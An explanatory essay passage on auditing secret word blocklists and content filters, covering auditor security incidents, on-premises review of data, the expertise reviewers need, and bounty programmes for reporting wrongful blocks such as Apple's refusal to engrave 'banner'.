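#### Another holder of the secret

Kerckhoffs's worry about how many people hold a secret also applies to auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In May, others systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Having auditors work on the audited company's premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, reduces this risk.

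Auditors can also do useful work while the data stays on the operator's servers. In a separate pilot, Anthropic supported outside research on conversation data but kept the raw data and all the computing on its own servers. Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people break its usage policies. An auditor of a blocklist could similarly run a million ordinary words through the real filter on the operator's machines and take away only the wrongful blocks, which would have included "banner".

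The auditor also has to be able to recognize a fault. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing, EconoTimes reports. Assessing Apple's list in Taiwan required someone who had lived there.

### Paying people to find faults

A bounty programme rewards outsiders who report faults, so the operator can keep the list hidden and still get some of the outside review lost through secrecy. The reward has to be worth more to the finder than anything else they could do with the discovery. A spammer who finds a wording that gets through may be able to use it on millions of messages, and a modest payment won't persuade them to report it. But nobody else would pay to know that Apple refuses to engrave "banner", so a small reward, or even a complaints form that somebody reads, might be enough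 to get wrongful blocks reported.

Bounty hunters can report only what they can see, so they would have missed TOM-Skype's surveillance list. They would also trigger a lot of blocks, so the hobby forum would have to exempt them from its bans. It could give registered testers a separate copy of the filter, where they wouldn't lose their accounts over blocked messages and nothing they sent would be delivered. But a spammer could also register and test drafts there without being noticed.
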